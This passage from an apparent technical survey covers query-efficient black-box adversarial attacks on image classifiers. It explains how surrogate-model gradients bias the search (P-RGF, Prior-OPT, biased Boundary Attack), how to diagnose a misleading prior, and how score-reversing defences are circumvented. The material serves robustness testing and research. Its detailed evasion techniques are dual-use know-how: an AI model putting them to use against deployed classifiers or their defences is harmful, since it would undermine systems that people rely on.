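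When the attack used tiles, the surrogate saved less (29%, 33% and 46%). Tiling makes the other draws more useful, so a surrogate has to be better to improve on them. Cheng and colleagues derived a second version of λ* for this case. If tiles reduce the search to 7,500 dimensions and keep a fifth of the gradient's squared length, the alignment at which the surrogate gets all the weight rises from 0.019 to 0.051.

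On Inception-v3, the surrogate's alignment fell as the attack progressed, and the average λ* fell too. A weight that suits the first step is therefore too high later, so the tester has reason to keep measuring α even if the surrogate is well aligned at first.

The results on defended classifiers are harder to interpret. Without tiles, P-RGF raised the success rate from 41.5% to 61.4% against JPEG compression and from 19.5% to 60.4% against random image transformations, but only from 50.3% to 51.4% against a denoiser. Cheng and colleagues smoothed the surrogate's gradient for these tests, so some of the gain may come from smoothness rather than knowledge of a similar classifier. Tiles without a surrogate raised the success rate against random transformations to 54.9%, and adding P-RGF raised it to 82.3%, so the surrogate's gradient probably contributed something more.

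### A biased estimate and an unbiased one

With enough queries, a blind estimate would approach the true gradient, but a P-RGF estimate with a fixed λ would not. In the example with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0145, the average of infinitely many draws would be 12 degrees from the surrogate's direction and 72 degrees from the true gradient. With only 50 draws, this bias is worth accepting because a blind estimate is about 83 degrees off anyway. With many more draws, the bias would be harmful, which is why λ* falls as q grows.

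*Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) criticises both P-RGF and guided evolutionary strategies for this bias. It argues that they follow a path shaped by the surrogate instead of the gradient of the function they are meant to optimise, and that the existing analyses cover only convex functions. Its method, CV-ZOD, uses surrogate directions to reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing the estimate's average.

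An unbiased estimate is safer if the surrogate is bad, but it may lose most of the gain. A simple way to keep the estimate unbiased is to subtract the slope the surrogate predicts from each measured slope, then add the surrogate's predicted gradient back to the final estimate. Even with the best scaling of the surrogate's gradient, this removes only a fraction α² of the variance. At α = 0.1, that is 1%, whereas the best biased combination raises the squared cosine by about 60%. Some bias is therefore hard to avoid for a tester with few queries and a weak surrogate.

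### Carrying the surrogate over to labels

A tester who sees only labels cannot measure a slope from one pair of queries. Ma and colleagues adapted the surrogate to Sign-OPT, an attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest.

Let θ be a direction from the original image x, and let g(θ) be the distance the tester must travel along θ before the label becomes wrong. The tester tries to make this *ray distance* as small as possible. The tester finds g(θ) by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. Narrowing an interval of length 10 to 0.0001 takes 17 queries, so measuring the change in g for 200 directions would take thousands.

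Sign-OPT needs only one query per direction, because it finds only whether g rises or falls. The tester turns θ slightly towards a random direction u and queries the image at the old distance. If the classifier still gives the right label, the boundary is farther away in the new direction, and the sign is +1. If the label is wrong, the boundary is at least as close, and the sign is −1. The attack multiplies each random direction by its sign, adds the results and turns θ in the direction opposite to the sum.

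A useful prior for this attack is the gradient of the surrogate's ray distance. Binary search computes the distance but not its gradient, so Ma and colleagues obtain the gradient in two steps.

1. Use binary search on the surrogate to find the distance ρ₀ at which its label changes along θ. These queries are free.
2. At that point, compute the gradient of the surrogate's margin with respect to θ, holding the distance fixed at ρ₀. In an untargeted attack, the margin h is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class.

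At the surrogate's boundary, h is zero. If turning θ raises h, the ray must go farther to bring h back to zero, so the ray distance rises too. The implicit function theorem makes this exact:

∇g(θ) = −∇h(θ, ρ₀) / (∂h/∂ρ)

where both derivatives are taken at ρ₀. The denominator is a single number, and normally a negative one because the margin falls as the ray crosses the boundary. The two gradients therefore have the same direction. At any other distance, the formula does not guarantee this. The biased Boundary Attack, by contrast, computes the surrogate's gradient at the tested classifier's boundary, which the surrogate may place somewhere else.

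In a targeted attack, the ray may never enter the target class on the surrogate. Ma and colleagues then use the class that the surrogate predicts slightly beyond the tested classifier's boundary or, failing that, the first wrong class along the ray. The prior can therefore point towards a class other than the target, which may partly explain why their gains are smaller in targeted attacks.

### How a good prior can be wasted

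The best possible estimate from the surrogate's direction and a set of random ones is the projection of the true gradient onto the space they span. The tester calculates it by making the directions perpendicular to one another, starting with the surrogate's, then multiplying each by the slope along it and adding the results. If the target model returns only labels, finding each slope takes a binary search.

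*Prior-Sign-OPT* avoids the binary searches by using only signs, for the surrogate's direction as well as the random ones. Let c be the average absolute cosine between the gradient and a random direction, which is about √(2/(πd)). Ma and colleagues prove that the expected cosine is √q × c without a prior. With one prior, taking α as positive, it is

[α + (q − 1) √(1 − α²) c] / √q

where c is now for d − 1 dimensions.

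The surrogate's direction gets only the same weight as each random one. With 200 directions, it supplies 1/200 of the estimate's squared length, however good it is. If the surrogate's gradient is exactly right, the other 199 directions are at right angles to the true gradient and add only noise. The expected cosine is then 1/√200, or 0.07. Without the prior, the attack would have reached a cosine of about 0.20 for an image with 3,072 dimensions.

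*Prior-OPT* spends a few more queries to correct this. It still combines the random directions by their signs, but it treats their sum as a single direction. It then uses binary search to measure the slopes along the surrogate's direction and along this combined direction, and weights each by its slope. A good prior therefore gets a large weight and a useless one almost none, and the tester never has to estimate α. The expected squared cosine with one prior is

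α² + (1 − α²) × [2(q − 2)/π + 1] / (d − 1)

The next table gives the resulting cosines for 200 directions and two image sizes. Without a prior, the cosine is 0.204 for images of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.029 for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| α | Prior-Sign-OPT, d = 3,072 | Prior-OPT, d = 3,072 | Prior-Sign-OPT, d = 150,528 | Prior-OPT, d = 150,528 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
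| 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.226 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.3 | 0.214 | 0.357 | 0.049 | 0.301 |
| 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.622 | 0.066 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 1 | 0.071 | 1 |

On the smaller image, no single prior can raise Prior-Sign-OPT's cosine above 0.215, and a prior with an alignment above about 0.61 makes the estimate worse than using no prior. On the larger image, even a perfect prior helps because blind sampling is much worse there, but Prior-Sign-OPT still loses most of the prior's value.

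Ma and colleagues show that one prior improves Prior-OPT's estimate if α² is greater than about 2/(πd), which means an alignment of only 0.014 for the smaller image and 0.002 for the larger one. This condition compares estimates that use the same number of directions and does not count the queries used by the binary searches. If each search takes 20 queries, Prior-OPT uses about 40 more queries per estimate than Sign-OPT, which could use them to test 40 more random directions. To beat Sign-OPT with those extra directions, the surrogate needs an alignment of about 0.09 on the smaller image and 0.013 on the larger one, which is still modest but more than six times what the original condition requires.

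### What the surrogate gained in practice

Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded the average ℓ2 distance of the best adversarial example found so far. When attacking ResNet-101, they used ResNet-50 as the single surrogate.

| Method | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 37.248 | 21.235 | 4.754 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, one surrogate | 34.150 | 18.733 | 3.019 |
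| Prior-Sign-OPT, five surrogates | 29.601 | 14.195 | 1.951 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 18.355 | 7.100 | 2.158 |
| Prior-OPT, five surrogates | 15.556 | 5.395 | 1.605 |

With one surrogate, Prior-OPT reached an average distance of 7.1 after 2,000 queries, while the attack without a surrogate was still at 9.0 after 5,000. By 10,000 queries, one surrogate had reduced the distance by 55% and five had reduced it by 66%. Prior-OPT saves queries but takes more computing time. An attack with 10,000 queries took 342 seconds per image with Prior-OPT and 112 with Sign-OPT on the same type of processor.

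On ResNet-101, the biased Boundary Attack reached 7.295 after 10,000 queries with the same surrogate as Prior-OPT, which was worse than Sign-OPT without a surrogate. But Ma and colleagues had switched off the attack's Perlin noise and mask, which contributed most of its success in Brunner and colleagues' own test. The result shows that Prior-OPT uses a surrogate better, but not how it would compare with the full biased attack.

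A surrogate can also supply the starting direction. Ma and colleagues ran a white-box attack on the surrogate and used its result as the first θ. On ResNet-101, this cut Prior-OPT's distance after 1,000 queries from 18.355 to 4.932, but made almost no difference after 10,000 queries (2.107 instead of 2.158). On Inception-v4, it cut the early distance from 49.279 to 22.852 but slightly increased the final distance, from 4.027 to 4.548. The direction that looked best at first seems to have led some searches to a worse part of the boundary. This start is still worth using for a tester with 1,000 queries, but one with 10,000 has reason to test it first.

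### Combining several surrogates

With several surrogates, Prior-OPT first makes their gradient directions perpendicular to one another, and α² in its formula becomes the sum of the squared alignments of the resulting directions. If two surrogates each have an alignment of 0.1 and their gradients are already perpendicular, the sum is 0.02. If the cosine between their gradients is 0.9, the second surrogate adds only about 0.0005 to the first one's 0.01, because it mostly repeats the same information, but it still requires another binary search.

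This helps explain why adding a fourth and fifth surrogate made little difference on ResNet-101. The final distance was 1.653 with three surrogates, 1.596 with four and 1.605 with five.

The type of surrogate can matter more than the number. Against a Swin transformer, Prior-OPT reached a distance of 9.625 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, little better than the 9.899 it reached with no surrogate. ConViT, a transformer with some features of convolutional networks, reduced the distance to 5.558 on its own and to 4.896 when combined with ResNet-50. Most of the pair's gain therefore came from using a surrogate more like the tested classifier. Adding more surrogates also helped in this case, and with five the distance fell to 2.577.

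Surrogates can also help when the tested classifier was trained in a very different way. Ma and colleagues attacked CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, after turning it into a classifier with 1,000 class names. The surrogates were all trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Within 10,000 queries, the attack reached a distance below 12.27 on 19.4% of images without a surrogate, 51.4% with ResNet-50, 73.4% with ResNet-50 and ConViT, and 89.8% with five surrogates. The test used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, so the gain could be smaller on images where the models disagree.

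To attack adversarially trained classifiers, Ma and colleagues used surrogates that were also adversarially trained. They got their best results by combining two surrogates trained against different kinds of alteration. A tester who suspects a defence but does not know which one could choose surrogates the same way.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) builds on this work. Its ARS-OPT method speeds up the ray search, and PARS-OPT adds gradients from one or more surrogates. The paper reports that the two methods outperform 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a CLIP-based model.

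### Why the attack still needs random directions

An attack that uses only surrogate directions, and no random ones, can do well early and then stall. Ma and colleagues tested this in targeted attacks on GC ViT, another vision transformer, with ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates. After 1,000 queries, the surrogate-only version of Prior-OPT had succeeded on 9.7% of images, compared with 1.0% for Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate. The surrogate-only version had reached 12.5% after 2,000 queries but only 12.7% after 20,000, by which point Sign-OPT had reached 61.2%.

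The surrogate-only attack stalled because it had just two directions to choose from at each step. When neither shortened the ray distance, more queries could not provide a new direction. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that attacks relying on transfer from a surrogate are not guaranteed to succeed on the tested model, though it says the same of known black-box attacks in general. Random directions don't guarantee success either, but they set a minimum for the expected accuracy of each gradient estimate, however bad the surrogates are.

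Some attacks transfer a distribution of alterations instead of a gradient. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* describes one called CGAttack, which learns such a distribution in advance, keeps some of its parameters fixed and updates the rest with queries to the tested classifier. The tester has to decide which parameters to fix, since an error in them will remain throughout the attack.

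## How a wrong bias fails, and how to notice

When a biased attack makes little progress, the prior may be bad, or the classifier may resist attacks of every kind. The final success rate is not enough to tell which. Comparing the individual queries with those of an unbiased control run usually is, because a wrong bias fails in one of five ways, and each looks different in that comparison.

| What is wrong | What the tester sees |
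|---|---|
| The prior carries no information | The attack is slower than the control run by about the same factor throughout |
| The prior points the wrong way | Biased draws succeed less often than blind ones |
| The support excludes the solutions | Progress stops at a floor while the control run keeps improving |
| The prior helps early and hurts late | The biased run leads at small budgets and trails at large ones |
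| The prior helps on average but fails on some images | The average improves, but the control run succeeds on images where the biased run fails |

### A prior that carries no information

A prior that has nothing to do with the tested classifier wastes a constant share of the queries. If half the draws are biased and none of them help, every stage of the attack needs twice as many queries, which is the most this mix can require. Adding a vector to every draw wastes fewer queries. At w = 0.3, the random part still supplies 84% of each candidate's squared length, so by the squared-cosine rule the attack needs about 18% more queries. In both cases, a plot of distance against queries has the same shape as the control run's plot, but stretched along the query axis.

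Surrogates with ordinary training come close to this when the tested classifier is adversarially trained. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and let the attacks change each colour value by at most 4/255. Any wrong label counted as a success.

| Attack | How it uses surrogates | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
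|---|---|---:|---:|
| LGV | Attacks many variants of one surrogate | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| BASES | Reweights ten surrogates after each answer | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | Searches a small set of patterns learned from four surrogates | 89.6% | 3.6% |

Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on 16.1% of images against the robust network. It differs from the other three attacks in too many ways to serve as a control, but its result shows that a search without a surrogate can find adversarial examples that searches guided by these surrogates miss.

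In a further test, which seems to have allowed larger alterations, doubling the query budget raised BASES's success rate on the robust network only from 13.8% to 14.1%, while TREMBA's rose from 32.7% to 37.8%. BASES can only try different mixtures of its ten surrogates, so if they all miss the same weaknesses in the target, more queries won't help it find them.

Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary surrogates with robust ones. The GHOST attack gives the cleanest comparison because its two surrogates were both WideResNet-101-2 models and differed only in their training. The robust surrogate raised the success rate from 0.5% to 8.2% against a robust Swin-L transformer, but lowered it from 49.4% to 18.0% against the ordinary ResNet-50. Averaged across the attacks, robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points against robust classifiers and lowered it by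 35 points against the ordinary one.

BASES had the highest success rate on Swin-L, rising from 1.3% with ten ordinary surrogates to 12.6% with two robust ones. The two sets differed in more than their training, however, because one of the robust surrogates was a Swin-B, a smaller model with the same design and kind of defence as the target. Even with that advantage, the attack failed on about seven out of eight images.

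Gradient alignment helps explain these results. On 1,000 images, the robust classifiers' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the robust models had very different architectures. One defended classifier, which combined a robust model with an ordinary one, was an exception. It ranked second against strong white-box attacks, yet several surrogate-based attacks succeeded against it more often than against older, simpler defences. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary component shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates. A tester who doesn't know how a classifier was trained can therefore use both kinds of surrogate and record which one works.

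### A prior that points the wrong way

If a label-only attack adds the prior to every draw, a prior that points even slightly against the true gradient can nearly stop it. On a 224 by 224 pixel image with w = 0.3 and a flat boundary, a surrogate's direction only 0.6 degrees past a right angle to the true gradient (α = −0.01) cuts the success rate of sideways steps from 50% to about 5%. Reversing the prior would raise the success rate to 95%.

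The attack's step-size rule can hide a wrong bias. The Boundary Attack shrinks its sideways steps when too few succeed, but on a flat boundary smaller steps succeed no more often. The steps therefore keep shrinking, and the search seems to have converged. The tester can check by continuing from the same image with unbiased samples. If the distance starts to fall again, the search had not converged.

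Clear published examples of this failure are rare, because studies usually report distances and success rates instead of acceptance rates. One likely case is the cello photograph in Brunner and colleagues' study, where using the surrogate alone increased the final distance. Attacks that measure the slope along the prior, such as P-RGF and Prior-OPT, mostly avoid it because they can reverse the prior's direction.

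### Solutions outside the support

An attack restricted to low frequencies can get stuck at a distance larger than the smallest one the full space allows. This problem is more obvious in the surrogate-only attacks that Ma and colleagues ran on GC ViT. When Prior-OPT took its directions only from ResNet-50, its average distance was 53.385 after 5,000 queries and still 53.385 after 20,000, while Sign-OPT kept improving.

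The attack reached smaller distances when it could sample from a wider range of directions. The surrogate-only version of Prior-Sign-OPT stalled at a distance of 51.0 with ResNet-50 and at 37.8 with ConViT added. When Ma and colleagues kept both surrogates and restored the random directions, the distance fell to 11.4.

A curve that merely flattens is weaker evidence. Triangle Attack, a label-only method that searches among low-frequency patterns, reduced its average distance on a vision transformer only from 12.1 after 2,000 queries to 10.1 after 10,000. Guo and colleagues' white-box attack found alterations about half that size on ResNet-50 using only the lowest sixteenth of the frequencies in each direction. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that Triangle Attack's search may have stalled before it reached the limit of its support.

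### Help early, harm late

Ma and colleagues' benchmark shows why testing a bias at a single query budget can lead to the wrong conclusion. The next table gives average ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on ViT, a standard vision transformer.

| Attack | Surrogate | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sign-OPT | None | 51.1 | 25.3 | 4.6 |
| HopSkipJump | None | 37.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 |
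| Biased Boundary Attack | ConViT | 22.7 | 16.2 | 8.6 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT | ConViT | 26.6 | 11.7 | 3.8 |

After 2,000 queries, the biased Boundary Attack was far ahead of Sign-OPT. But after 10,000, its average distance was almost twice that of Sign-OPT, and it had succeeded on 79.3% of images, compared with 98.3% for Sign-OPT.

This does not prove that the surrogate did harm, because the two attacks search differently. HopSkipJump, which uses no prior and estimates the gradient at the boundary from random samples, also starts ahead of Sign-OPT and finishes behind it. The proper control would be the same Boundary Attack without its surrogate, which the benchmark does not include.

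Prior-OPT and Sign-OPT make a fairer comparison, since both search over rays and use 200 directions per gradient estimate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Prior-OPT was ahead at 2,000 queries but slightly behind at 5,000 (8.8 against 8.6). In targeted attacks, it also lost its lead between 2,000 and 5,000 queries, and by 20,000 it was well behind (11.1 against 8.3).

One possible explanation is that a convolutional network makes a poor surrogate for a transformer. This fits the untargeted results for Prior-OPT, which stayed ahead to the end when it used ConViT, and also when ResNet-50 was the surrogate for ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family. But architecture cannot be the whole explanation for the biased Boundary Attack, which fell behind Sign-OPT on ResNet-101 too. With that closely related surrogate, it led by 11.8 to 21.2 after 2,000 queries but was only level at 5,000.

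A fixed weight is another possible cause of failure. Ma and colleagues kept the Boundary Attack's weight at 0.3, which gives every candidate a cosine of about 0.39 with the surrogate's direction, even if that direction has stopped being useful. Cheng and colleagues had already found that a surrogate's alignment can fall during an attack.

The problem seems to arise late in the search. When Ma and colleagues started the attack from an adversarial example made on ConViT, it reached a distance of 11.2 on ViT after 1,000 queries. It then took another 9,000 queries to reach 6.5, which was still behind Sign-OPT. A fixed weight could cause this slow refinement, but so could the Boundary Attack's own steps. Prior-OPT, which recalculates its weights at every step, also fell behind.

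The extra queries Prior-OPT uses to measure the prior explain part of the reversal. Its two additional binary searches increase the queries per gradient estimate by up to a fifth, so Prior-OPT makes roughly as many estimates with 10,000 queries as Sign-OPT makes with 8,300. At 8,300 queries, Sign-OPT's average distance was about 5.3, slightly worse than the 5.2 Prior-OPT reached with 10,000. The extra queries are therefore enough to explain the untargeted result.

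They explain less than half of the targeted gap. By the same calculation, Sign-OPT would have been at about 9.5, while Prior-OPT was at 11.1. Ma and colleagues also blame the binary searches, which they consider a poor use of queries when the prior is weak. Two other results suggest that the problem lies more in how Prior-OPT measures and uses the surrogate than in the surrogate itself. Prior-Sign-OPT, which skips those searches, reached 8.0 with the same ResNet-50, slightly better than Sign-OPT. Adding ConViT improved Prior-Sign-OPT to 7.5 but worsened Prior-OPT to 12.7.

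Measurement error may account for the rest. As the ray distance nears its minimum, the slopes that Prior-OPT measures become smaller, but its binary search still stops at the same tolerance of 0.0001, so the error has more influence on the weights. A tester could check this conjecture on a controlled model by tightening the tolerance late in the attack.

In Brunner and colleagues' ablation, the surrogate was most useful between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, so a surrogate does not always help early and hurt late. The tester has to find out when it helps and when it hurts for the attack and query budget in question.

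### Help on average, harm on some images

The average distance can improve while the attack fails on more images. Against a Swin transformer, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 had a slightly smaller average distance than Sign-OPT but a lower success rate (73.0% versus 74.7%).

This is only weak evidence that the surrogate hurt a subgroup, because a difference of 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 images could easily be chance. The average distance and the success rate also respond to different changes. Reducing one image's distance from 60 to 40 improves the average without producing a success. Increasing another's from 12 to 13 barely moves the average but turns a success into a failure, because the threshold is 12.27.

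To look for a subgroup that the bias hurts, the tester can list the images on which the control run succeeds and the biased run fails. Some images will be on the list by chance, because each run draws different random patterns. To estimate how many, the tester can repeat the control run with new random numbers and count the images on which only the first control succeeds. If the biased run's list is much longer than this count, the bias is probably hurting some of the listed images. The tester can then check what they have in common, such as their class, their contrast or a wrong label from the surrogate.

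A small pilot can miss the problem. If a bias fails on one image in 20, a random sample of ten images has a 60% chance of including no affected images. The tester needs 59 images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

### When the scores are false

A good prior can look bad if the classifier returns misleading scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that deliberately returns such scores. It keeps the top label the same but changes the margin between the top two scores, which attackers normally try to reduce to zero.

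The defence divides the scale of margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each one. If L is the true margin, the simplest version of the defence returns

2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. A candidate that lowers the margin from 5 to 4 has brought the wrong answer closer, but the attack sees a rise and discards it. It keeps candidates that make the right answer more secure.

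On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28 with this defence still classified 80.6% of images correctly after Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries per image, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence. The defence stops a search that relies on the scores from finding adversarial examples, but it doesn't remove them, because it doesn't move the decision boundary.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got past a second version of the defense that replaces the sharp reversals with a smooth wave. Their attack searches for lower margins until it has made no progress for a set number of rounds, then searches for higher ones until it stalls again, and keeps alternating. This reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% in their ImageNet tests.

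Fu and colleagues then proposed a defence against such alternation that breaks each interval into narrow pieces. A better candidate gets a lower score in some pieces and a higher score in others, and the attacker cannot tell which kind of piece a candidate is in. They report that this defence kept accuracy higher than earlier add-on defences did, even against their strongest adaptive attack. Like the defence by Chen and colleagues, it leaves the labels unchanged, and Fu and colleagues state that it has no effect on label-only attacks.

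A tester can mistake reversed scores for a prior that points the wrong way. Good candidates fail, and reversing the prior seems to help, although it actually moves the image further from being misclassified. The main clue is the control run, because false scores harm it too, while a bad prior does not. The tester can confirm the suspicion using labels, with a binary search for how far the image must move along the prior, and in the opposite direction, before the label changes.

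### A diagnostic procedure

The tester can check for all of these problems with a detailed log and a few extra queries.

1. *Check the scores.* Move in about 50 equal steps from the original image towards one of another class, and plot the margin. It may have some bumps, but it should fall overall before the label changes. A repeated sawtooth suggests a defence that alters the scores. Label-only attacks do not need this step.
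2. *Log every draw by its source.* Record whether the draw was biased or blind, whether the attack accepted it, how long the step was and how much progress followed. If the attack adds a vector to every draw, leave the vector out of a random tenth of them to create a blind group. Compare the two groups within the same run and at the same step length, because the step-size rule changes acceptance rates between runs. Progress matters as well as acceptance, since a sideways step at right angles to the gradient can succeed half the time and achieve nothing.
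3. *Compare with the control run at several budgets.* Choose the budgets in advance, such as 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries, and compare the runs image by image. A tester who checks after every query and stops at the first large difference will often mistake luck for a real effect.
4. *Reverse the prior.* If biased draws do worse than blind ones, return to saved images from that stage. Send pairs of candidates with the same random part and opposite signs for the prior. On a flat boundary, the two acceptance rates add up to 100%, so one of them must be at least half. If both are well below half, the boundary curves and the step along the prior is too long in either direction. Reversing the sign will not help, but a smaller weight may.
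5. *Widen the support when progress stops.* Continue from the stalled image with blind draws from the full space, and restart the step sizes. If the distance falls again, the support or the step-size rule was at fault. Repeating the test with the old support and new step sizes separates these two causes. If nothing helps, the image may be close to the smallest alteration that the search can find.

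### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester runs a label-only attack on ten images, with 10,000 sideways steps for each. Half of the steps are blind, and the other half include a surrogate's direction with w = 0.3. The tester logs three windows of 1,000 steps per image, so each window has 5,000 draws of each kind. All counts and distances here are invented.

| Window | Blind draws accepted | Biased draws accepted | Distance at end, biased run | Distance at end, control run |
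|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–1,000 | 2,300 (46.0%) | 3,550 (71.0%) | 31.0 | 44.0 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 2,260 (45.2%) | 2,305 (46.1%) | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| 9,001–10,000 | 2,250 (45.0%) | 1,500 (30.0%) | 7.9 | 6.4 |

The surrogate is clearly useful at first. In the middle window, the difference of 0.9 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 1.0, so these draws are not evidence that the surrogate still helps. At the end, biased draws do much worse than blind ones, and the control run has overtaken the biased run.

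The tester returns to the ten images saved after 9,000 steps and tries 150 reversed draws on each. The classifier still gives the wrong label for 435 of the 1,500, or 29%. Since the forward and reversed rates add up to only 59%, the prior does not simply have the wrong sign. The tester repeats the test with w = 0.05, and the acceptance rate returns to 46%, about the same as for blind draws. At this stage, the surrogate lowers the acceptance rate when its weight is large and has no visible effect when it is small, so the tester has no reason to keep using it.

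The number of draws needed to reach such a conclusion depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates. For rates p₁ and p₂, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

draws of each kind. This standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Acceptance rates | Draws of each kind |
|---|---:|
| 45% and 30% | 160 |
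| 45% and 40% | 1,531 |
| 45% and 44% | 38,766 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,055 |

A tester can notice a badly wrong prior within a few hundred queries, but a slightly unhelpful one may go unnoticed for the whole attack. Comparing success rates also takes many queries when successes are rare, even if one rate is twice the other.

The formula assumes the draws are independent, but draws on the same image share a stretch of boundary. If one unusual image supplied most of the failures, 5,000 draws would seem much stronger evidence than they are. The tester can guard against this by counting images instead of draws. If biased draws did worse than blind ones on nine of the ten images in the last window, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

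On this evidence, the tester would use the surrogate for the first 5,000 steps and blind draws after that. The new schedule needs testing on other images, because the tester chose the switching point after seeing the results for these ten.

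## Letting the answers to queries correct the bias

A switching point chosen on ten images may come too early or too late on another. The tester can let the attack change its proposal distribution as the answers to its queries arrive, rather than fixing the schedule in advance. The attack can use these answers to correct the direction it favours, the size of its alterations or the weight it gives a surrogate.

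### Carrying the last gradient forward

Plain NES discards its gradient estimate after every step, which is wasteful if the gradient hardly changes between steps. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues computed the true gradient at every step of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They remained correlated even when a single step had an ℓ2 length of 4, about as large as the total change an attack is usually allowed to make.

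Their bandit attack therefore keeps a running estimate of the gradient, called the latent vector v, and corrects it with two queries per round. The ℓ2 version works as follows.

1. *Start* with every entry of v at zero.
2. *Probe.* Draw a random direction u of length about 1, and query the images x + κ(v + δu) and x + κ(v − δu), where κ and δ are small step sizes.
3. *Correct the estimate.* The two images differ only along u, so the difference between their losses gives the slope in that direction. Update v by the rule below.
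4. *Move* the image a fixed distance along v, and repeat from step 2 until the label changes.

v ← v + η × [L(x + κ(v + δu)) − L(x + κ(v − δu))] / (κδ) × u

The published pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, which would lower the loss instead of raising it. The learning rate η sets how much one pair of answers can change the estimate.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, every entry of v stays between −1 and 1. The attack converts each entry to p = (v + 1)/2, which works like the probability that the colour value should go up. If Δ is the correction for that entry, the attack multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(2ηΔ) and converts the result back.

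A simple model shows what the running estimate could gain. Suppose the cosine between two gradients falls by a tenth for every step that separates them. The best way to combine old measurements is then to shrink each one by a tenth per step, which gives an expected squared cosine of

(1/d) × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 5.3/d

One fresh direction per step, combined with old measurements, is therefore about as useful as five fresh directions alone. With 100 queries, NES can measure 50 directions and take one step with a squared cosine of 50/d, while the bandit attack takes 50 steps at 5.3/d each. By the squared-cosine rule, those 50 steps guarantee about five times as much progress as the single NES step. The bandit attack does not discount old measurements in this way, so its real gain should be smaller.

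The next table gives the results for Inception-v3, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The query averages cover only the images on which NES succeeded.

| Method | ℓ∞ failures | ℓ∞ queries | ℓ2 failures | ℓ2 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Running estimate | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Running estimate and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the running estimate almost halved the failures and saved 30% of the queries. The average over all successful attacks still rises slightly, from 1,735 to 1,781 queries, because the bandit attack also succeeds on harder images. If it succeeded wherever NES did, these additional images took about 5,900 queries each on average.

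### Two schedules that change places

Square Attack can adapt the size of its squares instead of a direction. The squares usually shrink on a fixed schedule, and Yatsura and colleagues compared two of these. The original schedule halves the area of the squares after 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the query budget, so they shrink faster when the budget is small. The version in AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks for measuring robustness, starts with squares covering 80% of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with the original's 30%, and halves their area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries whatever the budget.

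On an image 32 pixels wide, the original schedule ends with squares about one pixel wide. AutoAttack's squares are still about 10 pixels wide after 500 queries and nearly 4 pixels wide after 5,000.

The following results are the percentage of images that one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last row is for the learned controller described below.

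| Square sizes | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original timetable | 72.3% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| AutoAttack timetable | 70.6% | 66.5% | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| Learned controller | 66.1% | 62.9% | 58.7% | 56.8% |

Yatsura and colleagues tested 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks. On every one, AutoAttack's schedule for shrinking the squares did better with 500 queries, and the original schedule did better with 5,000. The square sizes suggest that the original schedule switches to tiny squares too soon in a short attack, while large ones are still useful, and that AutoAttack's squares never become small enough for the final corrections in a long attack.

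This ranking does not hold on every dataset. On two robust ImageNet networks, AutoAttack's schedule was better at all four budgets. A tester who copies a schedule from a paper therefore has to match the paper's dataset as well as its budget.

### A learned controller

Yatsura and colleagues replaced the schedule with two small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of ten units. One sets the width of the next square and the other sets its colour, while the position remains random.

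The width network has two inputs. One is the time, encoded as log₂(t/5,000 + 1) after t queries. The other is a running success rate,

Rₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ) rₜ/0.25

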